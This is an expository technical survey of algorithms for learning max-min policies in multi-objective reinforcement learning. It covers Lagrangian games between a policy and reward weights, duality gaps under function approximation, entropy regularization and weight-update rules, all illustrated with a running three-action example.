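# Primal-dual and gradient algorithms for learning max-min policies with function approximation

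## The problem: one policy, several reward functions, too many states for a table

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. The standard setting has one reward function. When there are several, a max-min policy is the decision rule whose lowest expected return across them is as high as possible. Most algorithms for learning such a policy pit a learner, which improves the policy, against an adversary, which shifts weight toward the reward functions on which the policy does worst.

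The criterion suits problems where the average result can be good while someone's result is very bad. A traffic-light controller should not leave one road waiting too long to keep the others moving, so *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park et al., 2025) treats the waiting time on each road as a separate objective. A language model may serve groups of people with different preferences, with one reward function per group, and *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam et al., 2026) lists the fair alignment of language models among the emerging uses.

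### Markov decision processes and policy gradients

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ in [0, 1). At a road junction, the state might be the queue length in each lane, the action might be the next signal phase, and the reward might be the negative of the total waiting time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

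A policy π assigns to each state a probability π(a|s) for each action. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action, and stationary if it uses the same probabilities at every time step. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the discounted return is their sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, in which later rewards count for less. Since the sequence is random, so is the return. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes its average, the expected return:

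V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The value function V(s) is the same average for a process that starts in state s, and the action value Q(s,a) is the average when the agent takes action a there before following the policy. Write U(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach from s. Then U satisfies the Bellman equation:

U(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) U(s') ]

With this equation, the agent can make a one-step comparison separately in each state instead of comparing whole futures, because U(s') already summarizes everything that matters about what comes next. Value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge, and Q-learning does much the same from observed transitions.

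Policy gradient methods take another route. They give the policy adjustable parameters θ and move θ in the direction that raises V(π_θ). That direction is

∇V(π_θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

where A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behavior in s. A step along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. The agent can estimate the expectation from episodes it has played, without knowing P.

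### The max-min objective and a running example

Now let there be K reward functions, r_1 to r_K. States, actions and transitions stay as they were, but each policy has K expected returns, V_1(π) to V_K(π). The max-min objective is to

maximize over π the minimum over k of V_k(π).

Adding the returns gives a different problem. With equal weights, a policy that yields 10 for one user and 0 for another beats a policy that yields 4 for both, as Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

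A very small example, with one state and three actions, shows most of the difficulties. Action a_1 gives the reward pair (3,0), a_2 gives (0,3) and a_3 gives (1,1). The example appears in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which adapts it from a 1982 paper by White. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the max-min case.

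Suppose the agent acts only once. The best deterministic policy plays a_3, which guarantees a return of 1, while a_1 and a_2 each guarantee 0. Choosing a_1 or a_2 with equal probability does better, with expected returns of (1.5, 1.5), and no other policy does as well. If a policy plays a_1 with probability p and a_2 with probability q, its two expected returns add up to 2 + p + q. This sum is at most 3, so the lower return is at most 1.5, and it equals 1.5 only when p = q = 1/2.

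When the agent acts forever with γ = 0.9, the returns of these policies all grow tenfold, to 15 for the coin and 10 for a_3 under each reward function. A deterministic policy whose action depends on the time step can come close to the coin. Alternating between a_1 and a_2, starting with a_1, yields about (15.8, 14.2). The second return falls slightly short of 15 because the rewards from a_2 arrive one step later than those from a_1 and are discounted more.

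Randomization is therefore part of the solution here, not only a way to explore. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. This isn't true for the max-min objective, but *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) proves that some stationary policy is still optimal if policies may randomize. Randomizing can also help with objectives other than the minimum. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) scores policies by the sum of the logarithms of their expected returns. In its two-step example, flipping a coin to choose between two lopsided actions scores log 25, while the best single action scores log 16.

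### Why the minimum has no Bellman equation of the usual form

The Bellman equation depends on the expected return being a sum over time steps. The agent can split this sum into the present reward and the rest, and can optimize the rest without considering the rewards it has already collected. The minimum of several expected returns does not split this way.

Adding an entry state to the running example shows the failure. Suppose the process starts in a state where every action gives a reward of (3,0), then moves to the three-action state for a single decision, with no discounting. The best plan is to play a_2 for certain, for a total of (3,3). If the entry state gives (0,3) instead, the best plan is a_1, and if the process starts in the three-action state, the best plan is the coin. The right action in the three-action state depends on what the policy collects elsewhere, so it can't be determined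 from a number attached to that state alone. Kim and colleagues make the general point that an action's marginal contribution to the objective depends on the policy's entire vector of expected returns, which rules out improvement state by state. Siddique and colleagues give a similar example for a related fairness criterion, in which a policy that is optimal from the starting state looks wrong from a state it later reaches. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

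For a fixed policy, each V_k still obeys its own Bellman equation, so evaluating a policy amounts to K ordinary evaluation problems. However, there is no Bellman optimality equation for the best policy. Policy gradients remain available wherever one return is strictly the lowest, because the gradient of the minimum is then the gradient of that return. Where returns tie for the lowest, the minimum can fail to have a gradient. In the one-step example, let the policy play a_1 with probability p and a_2 otherwise. The objective is then the smaller of 3p and 3(1 − p), which rises with slope 3 up to p = 1/2 and falls with slope 3 afterwards. The optimum is at the kink, where the gradient does not exist.

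Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward function can almost never replace all K. The replacement would have to be a scalar reward, depending only on state and action, that ranks all policies as the max-min objective does. Such a reward exists only if one of the original reward functions gives the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case the others don't affect the objective. In the running example, the coin's expected return under any scalar reward is the average of what a_1 and a_2 earn, so it cannot exceed both, but the max-min objective ranks the coin above both.

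Their requirement is strong because the reward must rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best one. Skalse and Abate argue that this is justified because learning in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. But a fixed reward does badly here even if it only has to identify the best policy. Averaging the two reward functions gives 1.5 for a_1, 1.5 for a_2 and 1 for a_3, so the coin is optimal, but so are a_1 alone and a_2 alone, each of which leaves one return at zero. The theorem does not rule out a weighting that changes during learning, which is what the learner-and-adversary algorithms use.

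### The minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum

The max-min objective is easy to confuse with a second quantity. Let G_k be the return of a single episode under reward function k. The max-min objective averages over episodes and then takes the minimum, which gives min over k of E[G_k]. The second quantity takes the minimum within each episode and then averages, which gives E[min over k of G_k]. In the one-step example, different policies score highest under the two criteria.

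| Policy | Expected returns | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a_1 | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| always a_2 | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| fair coin between a_1 and a_2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| always a_3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

However the coin lands, one of the two rewards is zero, so its expected minimum is zero and a_3 wins.

The expected minimum never exceeds the minimum of expected returns. In any episode the smallest return is at most each G_k, so its expectation is at most each E[G_k], and hence at most the smallest of them. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality for concave functions.) A method that raises the expected minimum therefore raises a lower bound on the max-min objective, and the tighter the bound, the better the substitute. Long episodes tend to tighten it. If the agent acts forever with γ = 0.9 and tosses the coin afresh at every step, lucky and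 unlucky tosses partly cancel, and the expected minimum is at least 11.5, compared with 15 for the minimum of expected returns and 10 for a_3. But if it tosses once at the start and repeats the same action forever, the expected returns are again 15 each, while the expected minimum drops back to zero.

Some well-known methods optimize the expected minimum, or a welfare function that includes it as a special case, for different reasons. GGF-DQN, by Siddique and colleagues, extends the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values from stored transitions. "GGF" stands for the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them with decreasing weights. If all the weight is on the lowest return, the function equals the minimum. The network predicts a vector of returns, and the update picks the next action with the highest welfare for the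 one next state the agent observed. A correct choice would average over the possible next states first, but Siddique and colleagues found that average hard to compute and state that the method optimizes a lower bound. Their policy-gradient variant, GGF-PPO, does not need to replace the average with a single observed state.

The welfare-based Q-learning of Fan and colleagues, by contrast, maximizes expected welfare, so that a policy does not count as fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only across episodes. The agent keeps a running total of its rewards and picks the action with the highest welfare for that total plus predicted future rewards. It needs the total because the best action can depend on past rewards. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, an agent that can collect either (4,4) or (0,5) should take (4,4) if it already has (3,3),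 but (0,5) if it already has (5,0).

Byeon and colleagues describe this whole line of work as replacing the true objective to simplify the problem. That is fair to GGF-DQN but less fair to Fan and colleagues, whose problem is harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, when welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected welfare, even when a table would suffice, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. In the same setting, the welfare of expected returns can be computed efficiently.

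The expected minimum is a loose bound on the max-min objective, and it can also be hard to learn from. Park and colleagues (2024) adapted GGF-DQN to the pure minimum and ran it in Four-Room, a grid maze where they placed one item of one type and three of another, with a separate reward for each type. The smaller of its two average returns was 0.60, worse than the 0.76 of an ordinary deep Q-network trained on the plain average of the two rewards. Their explanation is that the predicted values start at zero, so the minimum of the pair stays at zero until the agent has collected both types, which rarely happens early in training.

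The right criterion depends on who bears the outcomes. If the same drivers pass a junction every day, averages over many episodes are close to what they experience. But if each episode is a different patient, choosing between treatments at random is hard to defend, and the survey cites clinical decisions as a case where randomized policies may be unethical. The algorithms with a learner and an adversary maximize the minimum of expected returns.

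### Linear and neural function approximation

Everything so far could be stored in a table with one entry per state and action, but realistic problems are too large for that. The traffic controller that Park, Nam and colleagues train for a 16-lane intersection observes 37 continuous numbers at each step. Even a crude grid with ten levels per number would need 10^37 rows, and most of those states would never come up in training. The agent therefore needs function approximation to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

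In the linear version, the designer chooses a vector φ(s,a) of d features for each state and action, and approximates the action value for reward function k by the inner product φ(s,a)·θ_k. The algorithm then learns only d numbers per reward function, however many states there are. A policy can also use features, with π_θ(a|s) proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·θ). A neural network learns the features as well as the weights, so it can represent far more, but its output is no longer linear in its parameters, which makes theoretical analysis much harder. For instance, Byeon and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the policy is a table, and then run it with neural networks, to which the proof does not apply.

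Without a table, the agent has only estimates of V_1 to V_K, and more data may not remove their errors, since the true value function may not be any combination of the features. A small error in a value usually does little damage in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in the max-min problem it can change which return looks lowest. For example, a policy that plays a_1 with probability 0.52 and a_2 with probability 0.48 has expected returns of 1.56 and 1.44. If the first is underestimated by 0.1 and the second overestimated by 0.1, the estimates are in the wrong order and the algorithm pushes the policy the wrong way.

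The policy class also shrinks. Suppose that in the running example each action has a single feature, equal to 1 for a_1, −1 for a_2 and 0 for a_3. The policy then has one parameter θ, and its action probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. This class cannot represent the coin flip between a_1 and a_2, because any θ that makes those two actions equally likely makes a_3 just as likely. The best it can do is θ = 0, which plays each action a third of the time and yields 4/3 under both reward functions. The shortfall of 1/6 is approximation error, which training cannot remove. Over all policies, the reachable pairs of expected returns fill a triangle with corners at (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), while the one-parameter class traces only a curve inside it. Arguments that rely on averaging any two policies are therefore no longer guaranteed to hold.

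Finally, the agent does not know the transition probabilities and must estimate returns from the episodes its own policy generates, so its estimates are poor for states that the policy seldom visits. The same episodes can serve all K evaluations, since each step reveals a whole vector of rewards. But taking the minimum of sampled averages biases the estimate downward. If the agent plays the one-step coin policy once and takes the lower of the two observed returns, it gets 0. If it averages two plays before taking the minimum, it gets 0.75 in expectation, and with a hundred plays about 1.38, compared with the true value of 1.5. The single-episode estimate equals the expected minimum in expectation, so an agent that takes the minimum after every episode optimizes the expected minimum rather than the minimum expected return.

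## From the minimum to a game between a policy and a set of weights

### Replacing the minimum with weights

The smallest of K numbers is also their lowest weighted average. Take any weights w_1 to w_K that are non-negative and sum to one. The average Σ_k w_k V_k(π) cannot fall below the smallest return, and it equals the smallest return when all the weight sits there. Therefore

min over k of V_k(π) = min over w of Σ_k w_k V_k(π)

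and the max-min objective is to

maximize over π the minimum over w of Σ_k w_k V_k(π).

Although this replaces a choice among K numbers with a choice among infinitely many weightings, the weighted sum is an ordinary expected return when the weights are fixed. Because expectations add, Σ_k w_k V_k(π) is the policy's expected return under the single reward function r_w(s,a) = Σ_k w_k r_k(s,a). That reward function has a Bellman equation, and any standard reinforcement learning method applies.

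The new expression describes a zero-sum game between learner and adversary, with the weighted return as the payoff. In the max-min problem the learner commits first, and the adversary answers with the worst weights for that policy. Suppose instead that the adversary commits first. The learner then faces an ordinary problem with the known reward r_w, which is far easier, but the result is the min-max value:

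min over w of the maximum over π of Σ_k w_k V_k(π).

The policy does at least as well when it is chosen after the weights, so the min-max value is at least as high as the max-min value. An algorithm can safely use the easier order only if the two values are equal.

When they are equal, the game has a saddle point, as Byeon and colleagues show, and the policy in it is a max-min policy. No policy earns a higher weighted return than this one at the saddle-point weights, and any policy's lowest return is at most its weighted return, so no policy can have a higher minimum. In the one-step running example, the saddle point is the fair coin between a_1 and a_2 together with the weights (1/2, 1/2). The coin's weighted return is 1.5 under every weighting, and at equal weights no action earns more than 1.5.

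At a saddle point, any return above the minimum has zero weight, because otherwise the adversary could lower the payoff by moving that weight to the lowest return. Often all K returns are equal, but not always. In the Four-Room maze, which has one item of the first type and three of the second, the first return is the lowest even under the best policy, so it gets all the weight.

### The threshold form

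The same weights appear if one starts from constraints. The max-min problem is equivalent to this one:

maximize t subject to V_k(π) ≥ t for every k,

where the agent chooses both the policy and the number t. At the optimum t equals the lowest return. To form the Lagrangian, give each constraint a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 and add the constraints to the objective:

t + Σ_k λ_k (V_k(π) − t) = t (1 − Σ_k λ_k) + Σ_k λ_k V_k(π)

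The learner maximizes this expression and can set t to any value. If the multipliers sum to less than one, the learner can raise the expression without limit by increasing t. If they sum to more than one, decreasing t does the same. An adversary minimizing the expression must therefore choose multipliers that sum to exactly one. The term with t then vanishes, leaving the weighted return. Park and colleagues (2024) derive the weights this way, treating the problem as a linear program.

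Max-min learning is thus closely related to the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one return V_0 while keeping the others above fixed thresholds c_k. The Lagrangian there is V_0(π) + Σ_k λ_k (V_k(π) − c_k), and much of the theory carries over. The max-min case is easier in two respects. Its weights stay in the simplex, whereas the multipliers in a constrained problem have no upper bound known in advance and grow very large when the thresholds are barely attainable. Theorems about constrained problems also usually assume Slater's condition, which requires a policy that strictly exceeds every threshold. The threshold form of the max-min problem always meets this condition, because any policy strictly satisfies the constraints when t is low enough.

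The two kinds of problem can also be combined. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, maximize the total reward of a population while guaranteeing at least α to each of many overlapping demographic groups. They note that maximizing α instead gives the max-min problem. Park, Nam and colleagues maximize the lowest of K returns while keeping other returns, such as the negative of greenhouse-gas emissions, above thresholds. In their dual problem, the weights on the K returns sum to one, while the multipliers on the thresholds only have to be non-negative.

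### Why the order of moves does not matter

Minimax theorems give conditions under which the max-min and min-max values are equal. In the standard version, both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is closed and bounded, and the payoff is concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's. The adversary's side meets these conditions because the weighted return is linear in the weights and the simplex is convex. But the return is not concave in the policy, and Byeon and colleagues point out that this holds even when the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

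Expected return need not be concave in the policy. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it goes right in two successive states, and going left in either state ends the episode with no reward. Always going right has a return of 1, and always going left has a return of 0. Concavity would require the policy halfway between them, which goes right with probability 1/2 in each state, to have an expected return of at least 1/2, but its expected return is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

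The way out is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action. Define the discounted visit frequency

d(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Each return is then linear in d, since V_k(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r_k(s,a). The attainable frequencies are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, one for each state s':

Σ_a d(s',a) = μ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d(s,a)

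Here μ(s') is the probability of starting in s'. The equation balances visits to a state against starts and arrivals there. Solutions of linear equations and inequalities form a convex set, so the average of two attainable frequency tables is also attainable. The policy π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a' d(s,a') attains the table d.

In the two-state example, averaging the visit frequencies of "always right" and "always left" gives a policy that goes right with probability 1/2 in the first state and probability 1 in the second. Only "always right" reaches the second state, so only its behavior counts there. The resulting policy earns 1/2, the average of 1 and 0. In terms of visit frequencies, the payoff is linear for both players and both choose from convex sets, so the order of moves makes no difference.

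The argument relies on each policy having one set of visit frequencies that applies to all K returns. Robust reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it treats the transition probabilities as uncertain and evaluates each return at its worst case, which can differ between returns. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a constrained problem with a positive gap between the two orders. The gap closes when the range of possible transition probabilities shrinks to a single value.

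### What a restricted policy class changes

The argument also requires that the learner can choose any point in the convex set. Suppose the learner in the one-step running example may use only deterministic policies. If the learner moves first, its best choice is a_3, with a minimum of 1. If the adversary moves first with weights (w_1, w_2), the learner earns the largest of 3w_1, 3w_2 and 1. This is lowest at equal weights, where it is 1.5. So the max-min value is 1 and the min-max value is 1.5. An algorithm that solves the easier min-max problem would report 1.5, which no deterministic policy attains.

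Softmax policies with too few features have the same defect. In the one-parameter class with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, the best max-min policy is θ = 0, with returns of (4/3, 4/3). At equal weights, the weighted return is (3 − p_3)/2, where p_3 is the probability of a_3. Because p_3 is highest at θ = 0, the policy the learner should find has the lowest weighted return in the class. Moving θ in either direction raises the weighted return toward 1.5. The min-max value is 1.5 and the max-min value is 4/3, so the game has no saddle point.

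Mixture policies close the gap. The agent draws one stored policy at the start of each episode and keeps to it, so the mixture's expected returns are weighted averages of its members' expected returns. The set of attainable return vectors is therefore the convex hull of the original set, and the payoff is linear in the probabilities of the draw. Eaton and colleagues let the learner choose a distribution over policies in this way, so a minimax theorem applies directly. In the example, an even draw between a_1 and a_2 restores the value of 1.5. With the one-parameter class, an equal mixture of θ = 5 and θ = −5 makes both expected returns about 1.497, compared with 4/3 for the best single policy.

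But the agent must store every policy in the mixture, because averaging the parameters is not the same as averaging the policies. For example, the average of θ = 5 and θ = −5 is θ = 0, which loses everything the mixture had gained. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) write in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that describing an averaged policy without storing the whole sequence of parameters is a difficult problem in itself. With a table, the formula for π(a|s) above would turn the averaged visit frequencies into one stationary policy, but that policy may lie outside a restricted class.

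Eaton and colleagues are concerned instead that a single policy in the mixture, and so a whole episode, may serve some groups very badly. They therefore count only shortfalls from the threshold, so that a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another. This protection can cancel the mixture's entire gain. With deterministic policies in the running example, any threshold above zero would exclude both a_1 and a_2, and the guaranteed return would drop back to 1.

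If the class is rich enough, a single policy does nearly as well. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, measure richness by a number ε. For every policy π, the class must contain a π_θ whose action probabilities in each state differ from those of π by at most ε in total. They prove that the min-max value over the class is then at most the unrestricted optimum and falls short of it by no more than

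(B_0 + B Σ_k λ_k) ε/(1 − γ),

where B_0 bounds the size of the main reward, B bounds the rewards in the constraints, and the λ_k are the optimal multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. Their proof scales visit frequencies by 1 − γ. For unscaled returns, the bound needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

In the max-min problem there is no separate main reward and the multipliers sum to one, so the bound becomes Bε/(1 − γ)². The theorem concerns the min-max value and doesn't by itself guarantee a good policy in the class. For the max-min objective, such a policy exists because the class contains one close to the optimal policy, and each of its K returns is within Bε/(1 − γ)² of the optimal policy's corresponding return. Both orders of play therefore give values within that distance of the unrestricted optimum, and the gap between them can be no larger. This argument can fail in a constrained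 problem, because the nearby policy may fall short of a threshold.

The bound is weak for long horizons. No return can exceed B/(1 − γ), so the guarantee is vacuous unless ε is smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the class would have to match every policy's action probabilities in every state with an error well below one percent. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policy classes in use don't approximate all distributions, since the network typically outputs only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. Such a policy cannot split its probability between two distant actions, as a max-min policy may have to.

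In an experiment by Paternain and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they grouped cells so that the policy had to behave identically throughout each group, the gap widened, which agrees with the theory in direction. With very coarse groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### The dual function

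The learner's best result against given weights defines the dual function:

g(w) = max over π of Σ_k w_k V_k(π)

When the adversary moves first, it minimizes g over the simplex. Every value of g is an upper bound on the max-min value, and any policy's lowest return is a lower bound. An algorithm has nearly solved the problem when it finds a policy and a weighting that bring these bounds close together. This test is less reliable with function approximation, because a learner that doesn't find the best policy for w underestimates g(w), so the apparent upper bound may be too low.

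For one fixed policy, the weighted return is a linear function of w, and its slopes are the policy's K returns. The dual function is the upper envelope of all these linear functions, and an upper envelope of linear functions is convex. It is also piecewise linear when states and actions are finite. At any weights, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for r_w, and only |A|^|S| such policies exist, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. Park and colleagues (2024) prove both properties. In the one-step example,

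g(w) = max(3w_1, 3w_2, 1),

which has the shape of a V as w_1 runs from 0 to 1, with its lowest point of 1.5 at w_1 = 1/2. The constant 1, which belongs to a_3, never reaches the envelope.

Because g is convex, every local minimum of the adversary's problem is a global minimum, however complicated the decision process is. The problem also has only K variables. The only difficulty is evaluating g, which takes a full reinforcement learning run for each w.

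The gradient, on the other hand, costs little once that run is complete. If the best policy at w is unique, it remains the best for all weights close to w, so g coincides there with that policy's linear function. Hence

∇g(w) = (V_1(π_w), …, V_K(π_w)),

where π_w is the best policy for r_w. There is no need to work out how π_w itself changes with the weights. At w = (0.6, 0.4) the best action is a_1 and the gradient is (3, 0). A step against the gradient, followed by a return to the simplex, moves weight from the first reward function to the second, which a_1 neglects. Algorithms that descend the dual function repeat this step.

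g has a kink and no gradient where several policies with different returns tie. The return vector of any tied policy is a subgradient there, meaning the slope of a plane that touches g at w and never rises above it. Minimizing g leads to a kink whenever the max-min policy has to randomize to balance the returns, because the optimal weights must then make several deterministic policies equally good.

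### Optimal weights need not reveal the policy

In the running example, the optimal weights are equal, but under them a_1 alone and a_2 alone have the same weighted return as the coin. A greedy learner picks one of the two actions arbitrarily, and either one gives a lowest return of 0. Park and colleagues (2024) call this indeterminacy. It occurs even with exact values and weights, so estimation error is not the cause.

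No choice of weights makes the coin the only best response. If w_1 is slightly above one half, a_1 alone is best, and if it is slightly below, a_2 alone is best. At equal weights the coin is a best response, but so is every other way of randomizing between a_1 and a_2.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in constrained problems generally, every optimal policy is a best response to the optimal multipliers, but a best response need not be an optimal policy. In their example, an agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third place, which connects them. Choosing each of the two available actions with probability 1/2 everywhere solves the problem. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which makes the weighted reward the same in every place, so every policy is a best response and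 knowing the multipliers does not help the agent find an optimal one.

They also argue that such cases should be common. Constrained problems often have only randomized solutions. A randomized solution cannot be the only best response to the optimal multipliers, because some deterministic policy is always a best response too. The same reasoning applies to max-min problems.

Their own remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent acts, and to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. The agent then switches between best responses as its shortfalls build up, as an agent in the running example could alternate between a_1 and a_2. Under suitable assumptions, its long-run average rewards satisfy the constraints. But the agent never settles on one policy, so even after training it must keep a running record of its rewards.

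### How policy entropy selects a policy

Park and colleagues (2024) make the best response unique by adding a bonus for randomness. In state s, the entropy of the policy is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus is τ times the expected discounted sum of these entropies. It is the same for all K returns, so it doesn't affect which one is lowest. It is also concave in the visit frequencies, so the order of moves still makes no difference. For fixed weights, the best policy is now

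π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q_w(s,a)/τ),

where Q_w is the optimal action value for the reward r_w, including future entropy bonuses. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, which removes the arbitrary tie-break.

In the one-step example at equal weights, the probabilities of a_1, a_2 and a_3 are proportional to exp(3/(2τ)), exp(3/(2τ)) and exp(1/τ). Dividing all three by exp(3/(2τ)) gives

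π(a_1) = π(a_2) = 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2τ))),

and a_3 gets the rest. As τ tends to zero, the exponential vanishes and both probabilities tend to one half, which is the max-min policy. The same formula holds if the agent acts forever, because with only one state the future is worth the same after every action.

The dual function loses its kink at the same time. In the one-step example it becomes

g_τ(w) = τ log( exp(3w_1/τ) + exp(3w_2/τ) + exp(1/τ) ),

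a smooth version of the maximum of 3w_1, 3w_2 and 1. Park and colleagues (2024) prove that entropy makes the dual function continuously differentiable in general, though their algorithm still estimates its slope from perturbed weights. Park, Nam and colleagues later proved that the gradient is simply the return vector of the regularized best policy, without the entropy bonus.

A tiny τ brings the policy at the optimal weights closest to the coin, but an algorithm never has exactly those weights. The table shows what happens in the one-step example when the weights are slightly off.

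| τ | Probability of a_1 and of a_2 at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Lowest return at (0.5, 0.5) | Lowest return at (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 each | 1.384 | 1.349 |
| 0.25 | 0.468 each | 1.468 | 1.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.498 each | 1.498 | 1.063 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 for one of them, 0 for the other | 0 | 0 |

With τ = 0.1, an error of one hundredth in the weights costs almost a third of the guaranteed return. With τ = 1 the same error hardly matters, but the agent spends nearly a quarter of its plays on a_3. Park, Nam and colleagues have general bounds for both sides of this trade-off. Entropy lowers the max-min value by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The gradient of the dual function changes at a rate of at most

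(1/(τ(1 − γ))) Σ_k (R_k/(1 − γ))²,

where R_k is the largest size of reward k. Halving τ thus halves the first bound and doubles the second. The first can be quite loose: for τ = 1 in the one-step example it allows a loss of 1.10, while the actual loss is 0.12.

Policy entropy makes only the learner's best response unique. Against the coin, all weightings are still equally good for the adversary, which is one reason some algorithms also add an entropy term for the weights.

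For a restricted policy class, a small entropy bonus may not be enough to give the game a saddle point. In the one-parameter class with equal weights, the learner gains by moving away from θ = 0 but loses some of the entropy bonus, which is highest there. Comparing the slopes of the two terms shows that if τ is at least 1/6, the loss outweighs the gain at every other θ, so θ = 0 and the weights (1/2, 1/2) form a saddle point. For any smaller τ, the learner still gains by leaving θ = 0, and the game has no saddle point. If the policy can set all three probabilities freely, the game has a saddle point for every positive τ.

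## How the adversary updates the weights

In each round t, the learner chooses a policy π_t for the current weights w_t, and the adversary then uses estimates of that policy's K returns to choose w_{t+1}. The adversary needs no other information, however large the state space is, because the K returns are the gradient of the weighted return with respect to the weights. Update rules differ in how far they move the weights in response to the estimated returns.

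### Three rules, one step of each

The bluntest rule moves all the weight to the reward function with the lowest return:

w_{t+1,k} = 1 if V_k(π_t) is the lowest return, and 0 otherwise.

GGF-PPO follows this rule when its objective is the plain minimum. A critic network predicts the K returns from stored starting states, and the next policy-gradient step uses only the reward function with the lowest predicted return. In their experiments, Siddique and colleagues used milder weights, each half the previous one, so the worst of four roads gets 8/15 of the weight and the best gets 1/15. They avoided the pure minimum because it considers only one user and can miss possible gains for the others.

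If the policy changes in small steps and the adversary always puts all its weight on the worst return, the updates amount to gradient ascent on the minimum return. This method has only a weak guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) combines policy gradient steps with an adversary that computes the exact worst-case reward for each policy, and it guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps much.

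If the learner instead solves each weighted problem completely, jumping can fail even on average. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards (3,0) and (0,1). The best policy plays the first action a quarter of the time, for returns of (0.75, 0.75). Whenever the learner plays the first action, the adversary moves all the weight to the second reward function, and whenever the learner plays the second, the adversary moves it back. The learner therefore alternates between the actions, and its average returns are (1.5, 0.5). Byeon and colleagues write that switching all the weight from one reward function to another guarantees only average-iterate convergence, and this example shows that even that guarantee depends on the learner moving gradually.

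Projected gradient descent, the step already described for the dual function, moves less abruptly:

w_{t+1} = the point of the simplex closest to w_t − η_w V(π_t),

where η_w is the adversary's step size. To find that point, one shifts all K numbers by the same amount and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the shift so that the total is one. Park and colleagues (2024) update their weights this way. A weight can land on exactly zero, and the learner then ignores that reward function until its return has dropped far enough to bring the weight back. With a very large step, the rule turns into the jump.

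Mirror descent generalizes this step. It chooses the w that minimizes

η_w Σ_k w_k V_k(π_t) + D(w, w_t),

where D is a divergence that penalizes distance from the old weights. Half the squared Euclidean distance gives projected gradient descent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_k w_k log(w_k/w_{t,k}), compares weights by their ratios. At the minimum, η_w V_k(π_t) + log(w_k/w_{t,k}) must be the same for every k, because otherwise moving a little weight from one reward function to another would help. Solving for w_k gives the multiplicative update:

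w_{t+1,k} = w_{t,k} exp(−η_w V_k(π_t)) / Σ_j w_{t,j} exp(−η_w V_j(π_t)).

The rule is also known as Hedge or exponential weights, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces it to 1990s papers by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire.

The table shows one step of each rule from weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and returns (8, 5, 2, 9), with η_w = 0.1. The last column gives the same policy's weighted return under the new weights, which was 6.0 under the old ones.

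| Rule | New weights | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to the worst | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Projected gradient | (0.133, 0.333, 0.533, 0) | 3.8 |
| Multiplicative | (0.317, 0.321, 0.289, 0.072) | 5.4 |

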